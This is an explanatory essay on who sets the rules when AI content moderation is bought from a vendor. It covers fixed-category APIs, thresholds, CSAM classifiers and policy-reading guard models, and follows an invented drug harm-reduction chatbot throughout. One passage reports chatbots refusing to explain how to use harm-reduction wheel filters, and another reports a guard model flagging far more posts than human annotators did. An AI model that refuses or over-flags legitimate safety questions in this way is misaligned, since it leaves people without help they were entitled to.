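# Who sets the rules when AI safety filtering is bought from a vendor

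## How a bought moderation service turns rules into decisions

Safety filtering in an AI application automatically checks what people write to a language model and what the model writes back. A filter tests each message against rules about unacceptable content, such as threats or instructions for a crime, and the application then shows, blocks or redirects the message. Companies that build applications often get the filter from another company. The rules usually come with it, and people who build, sell and study filters disagree about who should write them.

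A bought moderation service involves four parties. The vendor supplies the moderation service, and the model provider supplies the language model that writes the answers. The developer builds the application and connects it to both. The end user types the messages. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both a model provider and a vendor, because it provides language models and runs a free moderation service. A developer can request an answer and its moderation scores from OpenAI in a single call. A developer who runs an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud deals with two firms, because Microsoft applies its own content filters to the model by default.

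Most of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how five commercial services do this. The application sends a text to the vendor and gets back a set of scores, typically one for each category of harm. A score usually runs from 0 to 1 and gives the likelihood that the text belongs in that category. The application compares each score with a threshold and treats any score above it as a violation. Fixed-category services score text against the vendor's own list of categories, while adaptable guard models take a policy from the developer along with the text.

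### A question to a peer-support app

An app might offer peer support to people who use drugs, with a chatbot that answers when no volunteer is free. A user writes that they took a pill an hour ago and feel very little, and asks whether it is dangerous to take more. The app exists to answer such questions and works on the principle of harm reduction, which *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* (Gomes and Sultan, 2024) defines broadly as a pragmatic set of strategies for reducing the harms that come with drug use. A general filter with a category for illicit drugs may still flag the question.

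The app is invented, but real organisations that do this work have had the same problem. Gomes and Sultan report that in 2018 Facebook deleted Sesh Safety, a group of 50,000 people. Members mainly exchanged harm-reduction advice, and moderators removed any buying or selling. Facebook declined to comment on the reason. The Loop, a British organisation with government accreditation to test drugs, has also had posts removed from social media. The platforms were enforcing their own guidelines in these cases, and a bought filter may not have been involved. But a bought filter can easily make the same mistake of treating advice on safer drug use as promotion of drug use.

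Letting everything through can also cause harm. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) put twelve questions to four chatbots in July 2025, mostly about wheel filters, small devices that remove impurities and bacteria from a drug solution before injection. Llama 4 and a version of DeepSeek R1 refused to explain how to use one. ChatGPT-4o explained but recommended a 1–2 mL syringe, which is too small for many dissolved tablets. The refusals came from the chatbots themselves, the study did not test a separate filter, and the models are now old. Still, either the refusal or the bad advice could harm the same person, and a filter for the peer-support app has to account for both.

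### What goes into one decision

Someone has to choose which harms to list before a service can score any text. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has sixteen categories, including "Illicit Drugs" but also "Finance" and "Religion & Belief", which are sensitive topics more than harms. OpenAI's list has thirteen, including one for illicit acts but none specifically for drugs. Microsoft's default filters grade four kinds of harmful content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Of these three vendors, only Google therefore has a drug category for the question about a second pill.

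A category's definition matters as much as its name. Google's drug category covers the whole subject, including recreational and illicit drugs, paraphernalia, cultivation and even the medicinal use of marijuana, so the user's question belongs in it whether the writer is a dealer or a frightened nineteen-year-old. The question arguably belongs under "Health" as well, since that definition includes support groups, and two high scores would not show which category should count. OpenAI's "illicit" category is narrower. It covers content that gives advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, and the user gives none, so the question should pass. The chatbot's reply is more likely to be flagged, and OpenAI warns that even a safety-aware response can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. At Microsoft, the result would depend largely on whether the classifier treats taking more as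 self-harm. Microsoft counts first-aid tips as safe but rates a text that seeks advice on how to perform self-harm as medium severity, the level at which its default settings start to block.

A definition can also include exceptions. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset and a taxonomy for training guard models, includes a policy on controlled substances that lists what a model should not do and what it can do. The model should not encourage or assist the use of these substances, but it can give general information about their effects. A reply explaining why a second pill is risky is therefore allowed. Careful readers could disagree about whether the policy also allows a reply that suggests a smaller dose later.

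Facts about drugs don't settle which definition is right. In *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?*, Carpenter, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the terms of eleven platforms. They found that three, Reddit and two forums devoted to drug use, did not restrict discussion of drugs, while the other eight, including Facebook, did in some form. A forum about drug use and a site for family photographs have different purposes, which can justify different rules.

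According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier infers the boundary between safe and unsafe content from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, without access to the policy itself. It therefore applies the policy's definitions as the labellers understood them, and their habits and blind spots carry over into its decisions. The choice of examples also affects those decisions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its moderation model tended to link certain demographic groups with hate. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic sentences to its training examples, some about people and some about objects such as a black blanket, and average performance on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

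Labellers' answers also depend on how they are asked. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether a sentence should be removed, rather than whether it was toxic, and invited them to name the harm that might follow from keeping it and from removing it. The annotators would have kept 91.3% of what three guard models flagged. This is not an error rate for chat filters, because the annotators were two students judging 500 sentences from web pages, and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. But it suggests that people are more reluctant to remove text when they have to consider the harm removal might do.

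The guard models also disagreed with one another. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reached 0.60, but Meta's Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Because the models are similar in size, the paper suggests their taxonomies as a plausible cause. Llama Guard's categories derive from Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to intellectual property and privacy. Differences in training data could also explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who chooses a vendor also chooses some of the rules.

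### Where the threshold sits

A filter can over-moderate by flagging acceptable content (false positives) or under-moderate by missing content that breaks the rules (false negatives). Both errors depend on the rule being applied. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) shows this by testing models against several criteria. Under one of them, blocking a request that merely mentions a harmful procedure counts as a false positive, though the paper acknowledges that many real services would reasonably want to block it.

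Two measures describe how a filter performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of violating messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the filter also flags more acceptable messages.

Suppose the peer-support app handles 10,000 messages a day and 100 of them break its rules, for instance by offering drugs for sale. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any filter with these rates.

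| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Share of acceptable messages flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Violations caught | 90 | 70 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 30 |
| Acceptable messages flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 15% (90 of 585) | 41% (70 of 169) |

Most flags in both columns are wrong because acceptable messages outnumber violations 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the violations do. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids wrongly flagging 396 acceptable messages a day but misses 20 more violations, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing one violation is worse than wrongly flagging about 20 acceptable messages. That may well be true if the violations are offers of contaminated pills and a flag means a short wait for a volunteer, but it may not be if a flag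 means that a person asking about a second dose sees an error message. Somebody has to decide how many wrong flags to accept for each additional violation caught, because the table can't be used to determine that.

A vendor also can't work out one right threshold for all its customers, because a filter's precision depends on how much of the traffic breaks the rules, and the developer is the one who sees that traffic. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were violations, the same filter at the lower threshold would catch 900 and wrongly flag 450, so its precision would be 67% instead of 15%.

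One engineering rule of thumb, proposed in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), is that automated decisions should be at least as precise as those of human moderators and, within that limit, catch as many violations as possible. This is sensible for a platform trying to cut the cost of manual review. But it puts avoiding wrongful flags ahead of catching violations, and a service for young children might want the reverse.

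Vendors handle the choice of threshold differently. Google Cloud tells customers to find thresholds that suit their business and says it is not responsible for how they use the scores. Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium severity for its four harm categories and lets developers change it. OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag, along with raw scores for developers who want to set their own thresholds. Those developers still depend on OpenAI, which plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

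A Google score expresses the likelihood that a text fits a category, so a mild remark that clearly fits can score higher than a much worse one that fits less clearly. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score above "The robot slashed me up". Microsoft's settings grade severity, so a "medium" threshold there measures something different from a 0.5 threshold at Google.

### After the flag

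A flagged message does not have to be blocked. Hartmann and colleagues list age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels and reduced recommendation among the responses that platforms use, and some platforms send only the cases near the threshold to a human moderator. Vendors' defaults differ here too. Microsoft's filter stops the request and returns an error naming the category. OpenAI's service leaves the generated answer in place, and OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy. The peer-support app could pass flagged questions to a trained volunteer, so that most of the questions it would have wrongly blocked would only be delayed. It would then need enough volunteers to read 585 messages a day, or 169 at the higher threshold.

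When a moderation decision is wrong, Microsoft advises developers to check the flagged text against the category definitions, adjust the severity setting, and build a custom category. If none of this helps, they can write to the support team with the context and an explanation of the error. At that point, Microsoft says, the problem probably lies in the policy definition or the model, which the developer cannot change. The procedure does not include end users. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* recognises that some end users may want to know how an application moderates content, but a user who wants a decision reversed has to rely on the developer to pursue it.

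### Three views on who should decide

One view is that the vendor should write and maintain a single set of categories for every customer. Another is that each developer should write the policy, since the developer knows what the application is for. A third is that the model provider should set some limits for everyone, the developer should adjust the rules within those limits, and the end user should decide the rest.

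The disagreement is partly about who understands an application well enough to define harm in it, and whether a small developer has the staff to write and test a policy at all. It is partly technical, because a developer's policy is of little use if the filter does not apply it as written. It is also about responsibility, because when the filter blocks the question about the second pill, someone should be able to explain the rule behind the block and change it if it was wrong.

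## The case for one set of categories kept by the vendor

A developer who wants the vendor to write the rules usually buys a fixed-category API, a hosted service that scores content using categories the developer can't redefine. Defenders see this as a strength, and they have a good case for some kinds of content.

### From a written policy to a score

The vendor writes a policy for each category, but the classifier is trained only on examples labelled under that policy. For its moderation model, OpenAI combined de-identified data from real use with expert labelling and synthetic examples. It also used active learning, which selects for labelling the examples most likely to improve the model, often those it classifies with the least confidence. To change a category's boundary later, the vendor has to retrain the classifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that gathering enough examples can be slow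 and expensive.

In symbols, the service gives a piece of content *x* a score *s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) for each category *c* and flags it in that category when

*s*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) ≥ *τ*<sub>c</sub>

where *τ*<sub>c</sub> is the threshold, which can differ from one category to the next.

OpenAI returns scores and flags, and reports whether each score applies to text, an image or both. This matters because seven of the thirteen categories work only on text, and the service returns 0 for those seven if a developer sends only an image. A photograph of a handwritten threat therefore scores 0 for harassment, which a developer could mistake for a clean result even though the service never checked the image for harassment.

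Accuracy differs between categories too. OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. In tests from September 2024, the model scored 0.950 on text for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.747 for illicit acts and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The measure depends on how common each violation is in the test data, so these figures do not rank the categories exactly. Still, a developer who worries mainly about threats probably gets a less accurate filter than one who worries mainly about sexual content.

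### What the lists include

OpenAI's thirteen categories fall into six groups: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Microsoft grades content on four harms, none of which specifically covers advice on committing crimes. Google Cloud has categories for finance, health and religion, which neither of the other lists includes. A bank that wants its chatbot to avoid investment advice would get some help from Google's finance category, but ordinary questions about overdrafts would presumably score high too.

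The definitions in OpenAI's list contain further choices, all defensible, that another vendor could reasonably have made differently. Hate includes attacks based on caste or disability, while hateful content about chess players counts as harassment. Self-harm includes eating disorders. The general sexual category exempts sex education and wellness, but the category for sexual content involving someone under 18 has no stated exemption, so it might cover an adult survivor's account of childhood abuse. The category for illicit acts doesn't specify a country, although an act can be a crime in one place and legal in another.

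### What a developer can and cannot change

A developer who uses OpenAI's service chooses the thresholds, the responses and which categories to act on. According to *omni-moderation*, OpenAI's reference page for the model, the developer can also stay on a dated version to keep its behaviour consistent when OpenAI upgrades the default. But OpenAI still defines the categories, and the service does not support fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples). Microsoft gives customers somewhat more control by letting them build custom categories.

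Changing a threshold cannot fix a category whose definition fits the app badly. Suppose a drug category scores the question about a second pill at 0.80 and a veiled offer to sell pills at 0.65. A peer-support app needs to flag the offer and pass the question, but any threshold low enough to flag the offer also flags the question. The developer could combine several scores or ignore the drug category, but both remedies still depend on what the vendor chose to measure.

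Some newer products offer much more control over settings and have the same limit. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, present an open-source platform built around a guard model that takes its settings afresh with every request. The developer lists the categories that count as unsafe and supplies a threshold. The model then answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform turns the model's raw scores for those two words, *z*<sub>safe</sub> and *z*<sub>unsafe</sub>, into a probability:

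*p*<sub>unsafe</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / [exp(*z*<sub>safe</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>)]

The platform flags the content if this probability reaches the threshold, and the paper suggests thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A creative-writing site could switch off the political category, while a bank could focus on leaked data and fraudulent advice.

These settings can matter a great deal, as Wang and Li's comparison with Qwen3Guard shows. Qwen3Guard marks some content as controversial, and its user can treat all of that content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, here out of 100) of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On the Aegis test of prompts, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The model was the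 same in both modes, so the people who labelled the two datasets probably had different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

A customer who can switch a category on may still need to define it. A site that wants to allow political satire but block calls for political violence has to specify where one ends and the other begins, and Wang and Li describe no setting for that. They acknowledge that priorities differ between countries and that adapting the model to local law and culture requires fine-tuning, which their company sells. They released the model under a permissive licence, so a developer with the skill and the data could fine-tune it independently, which customers of a closed service like OpenAI's cannot do.

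### Why leave the rules to the vendor

Writing a usable safety policy is hard. When OpenAI released ready-made policies for apps used by teenagers, it described defining such policies as one of the biggest challenges developers face, since the rules have to capture risks specific to teenagers and work consistently in real systems. A large vendor can pay for a specialist in eating disorders, which a two-person start-up is unlikely to have, and spread the cost over all its customers. But the teen policies also weaken this argument a little. OpenAI published them as text that developers can give to a model, so developers can evidently use a vendor's expertise without accepting definitions they can't change.

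A vendor with many customers can collect tens of thousands of well-labelled examples of a single harm, which few small developers could do. In October 2025, when OpenAI launched gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads the developer's own policy, it conceded that classifiers trained on that many examples could still perform better. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Fixed classifiers are also fast and cheap to run. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for a slower model that checks it against a written policy. In some OpenAI launches, this slower kind of safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. The moderation service is free, with a limit of 5,000 requests a day on the lowest tier and 10,000 on the next. The higher limit would just cover the messages to the peer-support app imagined earlier, if the app did not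 check the chatbot's replies separately.

Shared categories make applications easier to compare. A researcher can test a vendor's service once and learn something about every application that uses it, and outside audits of these services depend on this. If each developer wrote a private policy, an outsider would have to obtain and test every one. Shared categories also let a company use one definition of hate across all its products, although two applications with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 will still handle many messages differently.

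Defenders also value fixed categories as a minimum standard. When the vendor writes the rules, a careless developer cannot forget to cover self-harm or quietly narrow the definition of a threat. The categories protect users only if a flag leads to action, though, and a careless developer can ignore OpenAI's scores. Vendors set a firmer minimum when they block content themselves, as Microsoft does by default, or attach conditions to access.

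### The classifier for child sexual abuse images

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. CSAM is one of the strongest cases for letting a vendor set a category for all its customers. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing these images is a crime in most of the world. The law therefore largely defines the category, and an ordinary developer cannot lawfully collect images to train or test a filter. OpenAI could use access-controlled data from past cases because it worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of such material.

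Services can find known CSAM images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of images that experts have verified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to judge it from its content. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a competing service made with the child-safety organisation Thorn, checks for a match first and runs its classifier only if it finds none. The classifier gives each image three scores that add up to 1, for pornography without children, CSAM and everything else. Hive's customers, like OpenAI's, receive scores for classes that the vendor has fixed.

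OpenAI tested its classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse, but that follows from the first result. If 100 abusive images used to be among 1,000 flags and are now among 520, precision has risen from 10% to 19%. Reviewers would have far fewer images to check, but the classifier would not find more abuse.

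Three early partners also reported results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures cannot be compared directly because fal measured precision, SafetyKit measured recall, and invideo AI's ban rate depends partly on its own enforcement rules.

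The most troubling result appears in the model card, a document on the classifier's training, performance and limits that OpenAI (2026) published with the release. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images in the first group at two and a half to four times the rate in the others. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to find. Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers have not published model cards.

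ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists further limits from the card. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, OpenAI has not tested it on video, and its precision on real traffic can differ greatly from its precision on a prepared test set. ROOST makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content, which worked with the classifier from launch. One of ROOST's staff also co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, so that article's praise for OpenAI's openness comes partly from a partner, although the unflattering numbers come from OpenAI itself.

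OpenAI gives free access only to organisations that apply and are approved. According to ROOST, they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This is the kind of minimum standard that defenders want, and it covers what the customer does as well as how the vendor defines the category. It can exclude developers who lack a review team, although ROOST offers Coop free to fill that gap. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the company's general moderation service cannot replace dedicated CSAM detection, and the service's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

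Even for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the law sets no threshold for flagging an image, so each platform has to decide how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. But developers have little reason to want a different definition, because almost no application has a legitimate use for such images. By contrast, some applications exist entirely to provide drug advice, sexual health information or violent fiction, and developers can lawfully gather examples of these. The success of a shared CSAM classifier is therefore weak evidence that vendors should define those subjects for everyone.

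### One company's judgement in every application

Critics of fixed categories can argue that consistency is also a weakness. If thousands of applications use the same service, they all share one company's view of what counts as hate or illicit advice, along with its mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British government's database of abuse images, to perform differently from the CSAM classifier. One classifier may therefore catch an image that another misses, but an image that gets past the CSAM classifier is likely to get past every service if they all use it.

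A defender can answer that a shared mistake is easier to find and correct. OpenAI measured the racial gap once, every customer can now take it into account, and a better version of the filter would help all of them. Each developer can also decide what to do with the vendor's scores. A small company's realistic alternative may be no filter at all. ROOST notes that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing, and it attributes much of this to a lack of tools.

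This is a good answer when everyone would agree that the classifier has made an error. If it misses an image of abuse, for example, every customer gains when the vendor fixes it. The answer is less convincing when customers want different rules. The peer-support app needs a drug category that lets through questions about a second dose, while a game for ten-year-olds may need one that blocks those questions and alerts an adult. If the vendor changes the category to suit the app, it will suit the game less well.

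## The case for letting each developer write the policy

The peer-support app and the children's game could share one guard model, a model that judges messages to or from another model, if each developer wrote its own rule about drugs. Each developer would send its policy with every message, and the guard model would decide whether the message breaks it.

### From a prompt to a trained guard model

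In the simplest version, a developer puts the policy and the content into a general-purpose language model's prompt and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to refine a policy for this purpose. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set using only the policy. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. OpenAI reported that this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. It contrasted the method with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training technique that, in OpenAI's description, relies mainly on a model's own internalised judgement of what is safe. It also warned that biases from training could still affect GPT-4's decisions.

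In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) reported that the method was fragile. Dave Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti had led a civic integrity team at Facebook. They found that a model given a hate-speech policy with no list of protected groups might leave out gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. General models were also too expensive and too slow to check messages in real time. The two predicted that a new generation of models would specialise in interpreting policies.

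*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model that takes a policy and a text and outputs 0 or 1 to indicate whether the text violates the policy. Such a model can get most answers right without using the policy, because it has already learned roughly what hate speech looks like. The team therefore trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another. One hate-speech policy might prohibit even microaggressions against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. The same sentence can violate the first and comply with the second, so the model has to use the wording of each policy to get both answers right.

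Letting each developer write the policy works only if the policies are clear enough for different readers to reach the same labels. The team had one language model reword each policy, and a GPT-4-based tool labeled the same texts under both wordings. They then revised the policy until the two sets of labels nearly matched. People reviewed only the texts on which the labels differed, so a mistake the tool made under both wordings would probably have survived. The team also avoided rules that require guessing the author's intentions. A drug-support service can't easily avoid such rules, because a dealer may write only that he has "a few spare".

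### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model, so developers can download it and run it themselves. It comes in two sizes, both for text only. The developer supplies a policy and the content to classify. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, and the developer decides how to act on that verdict. The developer can also set reasoning effort to low, medium or high, trading speed for more thorough reasoning.

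The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, having it label content under a policy and rewarding it when its judgement matched a human expert's. This made reasoning that led to the experts' answers more likely. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the same approach.

Although the developer writes the policy, OpenAI's experts probably influence how the model interprets it. A policy might prohibit messages that "encourage" drug use without specifying whether a cheerful account of a night out counts. The model still has to classify that account, and its training rewarded it for interpreting policies as those experts would.

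OpenAI also writes policies for its own products. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and a lot of computing power for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks. The 16% peak in safety reasoning's share of computing power came during such launches. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI says updating a written policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. The company gives away a fixed-category service but relies on written, changeable policies for some of its own hardest cases, which is better evidence for the approach than a product announcement.

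OpenAI states two limitations. Reasoning is less accurate than well-trained classifiers, and it takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. To address the second limitation, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reads and, in some cases, runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on.

Both remedies would have drawbacks for the peer-support app. If a small classifier does not recognise the slang in an offer to sell pills, the offer never reaches the model that has the policy. Background checking would work for such offers, since a moderator could remove one within a minute. It would work less well for the chatbot's replies, because someone might act on bad advice about a second pill before the check finished.

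### Shieldstral: answering one question

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, works without writing out its reasoning. It is a small open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and accepts images as well as text. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) divides each request into an instruction, a query and a document. The instruction describes the setting and how strict to be, and can include a definition of unsafe content. The query asks one yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The document is the content being checked.

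The software converts the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a safety score between 0 and 1, with the same arithmetic as OpenGuardrails:

*s* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / [exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>)]

Here the developer writes the question instead of picking from a list of categories, as with OpenGuardrails. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) gives *s* = 1 / [1 + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub> − *z*<sub>yes</sub>)], so *s* depends only on the difference between the two raw scores. If the scores are equal, *s* is 0.5, the threshold Calvi and colleagues use.

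Mistral trained the model on about 54 million samples, most of them from public datasets whose labels the team turned into answers to yes/no questions. To make the model's answers depend on the question, the team paired the same content with different questions. For example, a violent text would appear once with a question about violence, where the right answer is yes, and again with a question about a harm it does not contain, where the right answer is no. A model that only detected danger would get the second question wrong.

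For 4.4 million of the samples, the team also had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. One such text, which proposes waiting until some people are asleep and setting the place on fire, appears with questions about physical violence and a neighbouring category. These pairs train the model to distinguish one harm from another. The peer-support app also needs the model to distinguish a harmful message about drugs from an acceptable one, a skill the pairs train less directly.

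The team made further choices that a developer never sees in the query. It gave each data source a level of strictness and wrote that level into the instructions:

| Strictness | Kind of data | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules; unsafe images | Subtle harms need aggressive flagging |
| Moderate | General safety, hate speech, toxicity | Balance between catching harm and avoiding false positives |
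| Lenient | Quality of responses, moderation of dialogue | Only clear harm needs a flag |

When a developer asks Shieldstral to be lenient about drugs, how the model applies that instruction depends partly on the datasets that Mistral put in the bottom row. The request may still work, but the developer should test how the model interprets "lenient" before relying on it.

The team also had another language model check the public labels and removed samples where it disagreed with the label. This presumably removed many plain errors, but it may also have removed cases on which reasonable people differ, where a developer's policy matters most. When a person and a model disagree, the person is not always wrong. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators, for example, would have kept most of what three guard models flagged.

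Finally, the team merged three versions of the model. One was trained on both the public and the generated data, one on the public data only, and the third was a general model included to help with following instructions. Adding the generated data had made the model much better at fine distinctions between categories but slightly lowered its performance on an established safety benchmark, and the merge recovered most of that loss.

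Good results on Mistral's own tests do not guarantee that Shieldstral will apply a real platform's policy well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with the policy of the social network Bluesky. It flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts, while human annotators flagged 2.7%.

### DynaGuard and rules outside safety

Some of the rules that matter most to a business do not appear in any safety taxonomy. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) give the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as a ban on giving discounts. With the help of language models, they expanded these to 5,000 and combined them into 40,000 policies, each with a simulated conversation.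 GPT-4o judged each conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than checking the whole policy at once, as their model, DynaGuard, had to learn to do. They trained DynaGuard first on labelled examples, a third of which included written reasoning, and then with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same case and favours the better ones. The model can give its verdict immediately or reason first. It can also explain a violation to the chatbot so that the chatbot can try again. In one test, this raised a small model's accuracy at following instructions from 57.3% to 63.8%.

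### A policy for the peer-support app

*OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), from LM Studio, whose software runs models on a user's own computer, includes a policy template. The template defines key terms, lists what violates the policy (label 1) and what does not (label 0), and ends with examples. The policy below is an untested illustration that follows this layout. A real service would want drug workers to write its own.

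> A supply message offers, requests or arranges the sale, gift or exchange of a drug, including by hints such as a price or a meeting place. Personal dosing advice tells someone how much of a drug to take or when to take more. Label 1 (violates) applies to a supply message from anyone; pressure on someone to take a drug; personal dosing advice from the chatbot; and a statement from the chatbot that a dose is safe. Label 0 (does not violate) applies to a question about the effects or dangers of a drug; an account of the writer's own drug use; general information about risks, including the risk of taking a second dose before the first has worked; and advice not to take more or to get medical help. For example, "What happens if you mix ketamine and alcohol?" is labelled 0, and "Got a few spare if anyone's near the station" is labelled 1.

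Suppose a user writes, "Took a pill an hour ago and barely feel it. Is it dangerous to take more?" With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer sends the whole policy along with this message. If the model works as intended, it reasons that the message describes personal drug use and asks about a danger, both of which are listed under label 0, and that it neither offers nor requests a drug, so the verdict is 0. If the user had added "and has anyone got another?", the message would also be a request for supply and the verdict should be 1. The app could still send that person to a volunteer instead of showing an error.

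With Shieldstral, the developer has to break the policy into questions. The instruction might describe a peer-support service for people who use drugs, ask for a moderate standard and say that questions about danger are acceptable. The query might be "Does this message offer, request or arrange the supply of a drug?" Suppose that the raw scores for the user's question are −1.2 for "yes" and 1.6 for "no". The difference is 2.8, so

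*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(2.8)) ≈ 0.06

and the message passes. For the message about having a few spare, suppose that the raw scores are 0.9 and −0.5. Then *s* is about 0.80, and the app flags it. These numbers are invented, but they show what the developer hopes to gain. In the earlier example of a fixed drug category, the question scored higher than the offer and no threshold could separate them. A question about supply could put the two in the right order.

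Checking for pressure to take drugs and for dosing advice from the chatbot would take separate queries, each requiring another run of the model. The developer could then set a different threshold for each query's score. gpt-oss-safeguard can apply all the rules together, but it answers more slowly.

The policy also forbids the chatbot from suggesting a smaller dose later, a point that the Aegis2.0 policy on controlled substances left open. An experienced harm-reduction worker might well object that some people will take more anyway and that advice to take less would protect them. The worker could point to the exact sentence that needs to change.

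### Why the developer should write it

Supporters mainly argue that the same content can be appropriate in one product and harmful in another. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) contrasts a cybersecurity research tool with a mental-health platform and concludes that there is no single "correct" set of categories. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that content prohibited under one policy "may be explicitly permitted or even promoted under another". Some developers also need rules that no general vendor would think to offer. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews.

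All these organisations make adaptable models, so they stand to gain from the argument. OpenAI's support counts for somewhat more because it also maintains a fixed-category service. OpenAI wrote in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which accompanied the release of its policies for teenagers, that "developers are best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. The argument is persuasive where an application's purpose changes what counts as harm, as with medical anatomy, but not for child sexual abuse images.

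A developer can also change the rule without retraining the model. Suppose a contaminated batch of pills reaches a city and the peer-support service wants every message about pills with a certain stamp to go to a volunteer. The service could add a sentence to a written policy the same afternoon, whereas with a fixed classifier it would need the vendor's help or a separate filter. OpenAI recommends its model for situations like this, where a harm is new and the developer has few examples of it. The developer would still have to test the change, because new wording can affect other decisions unintentionally.

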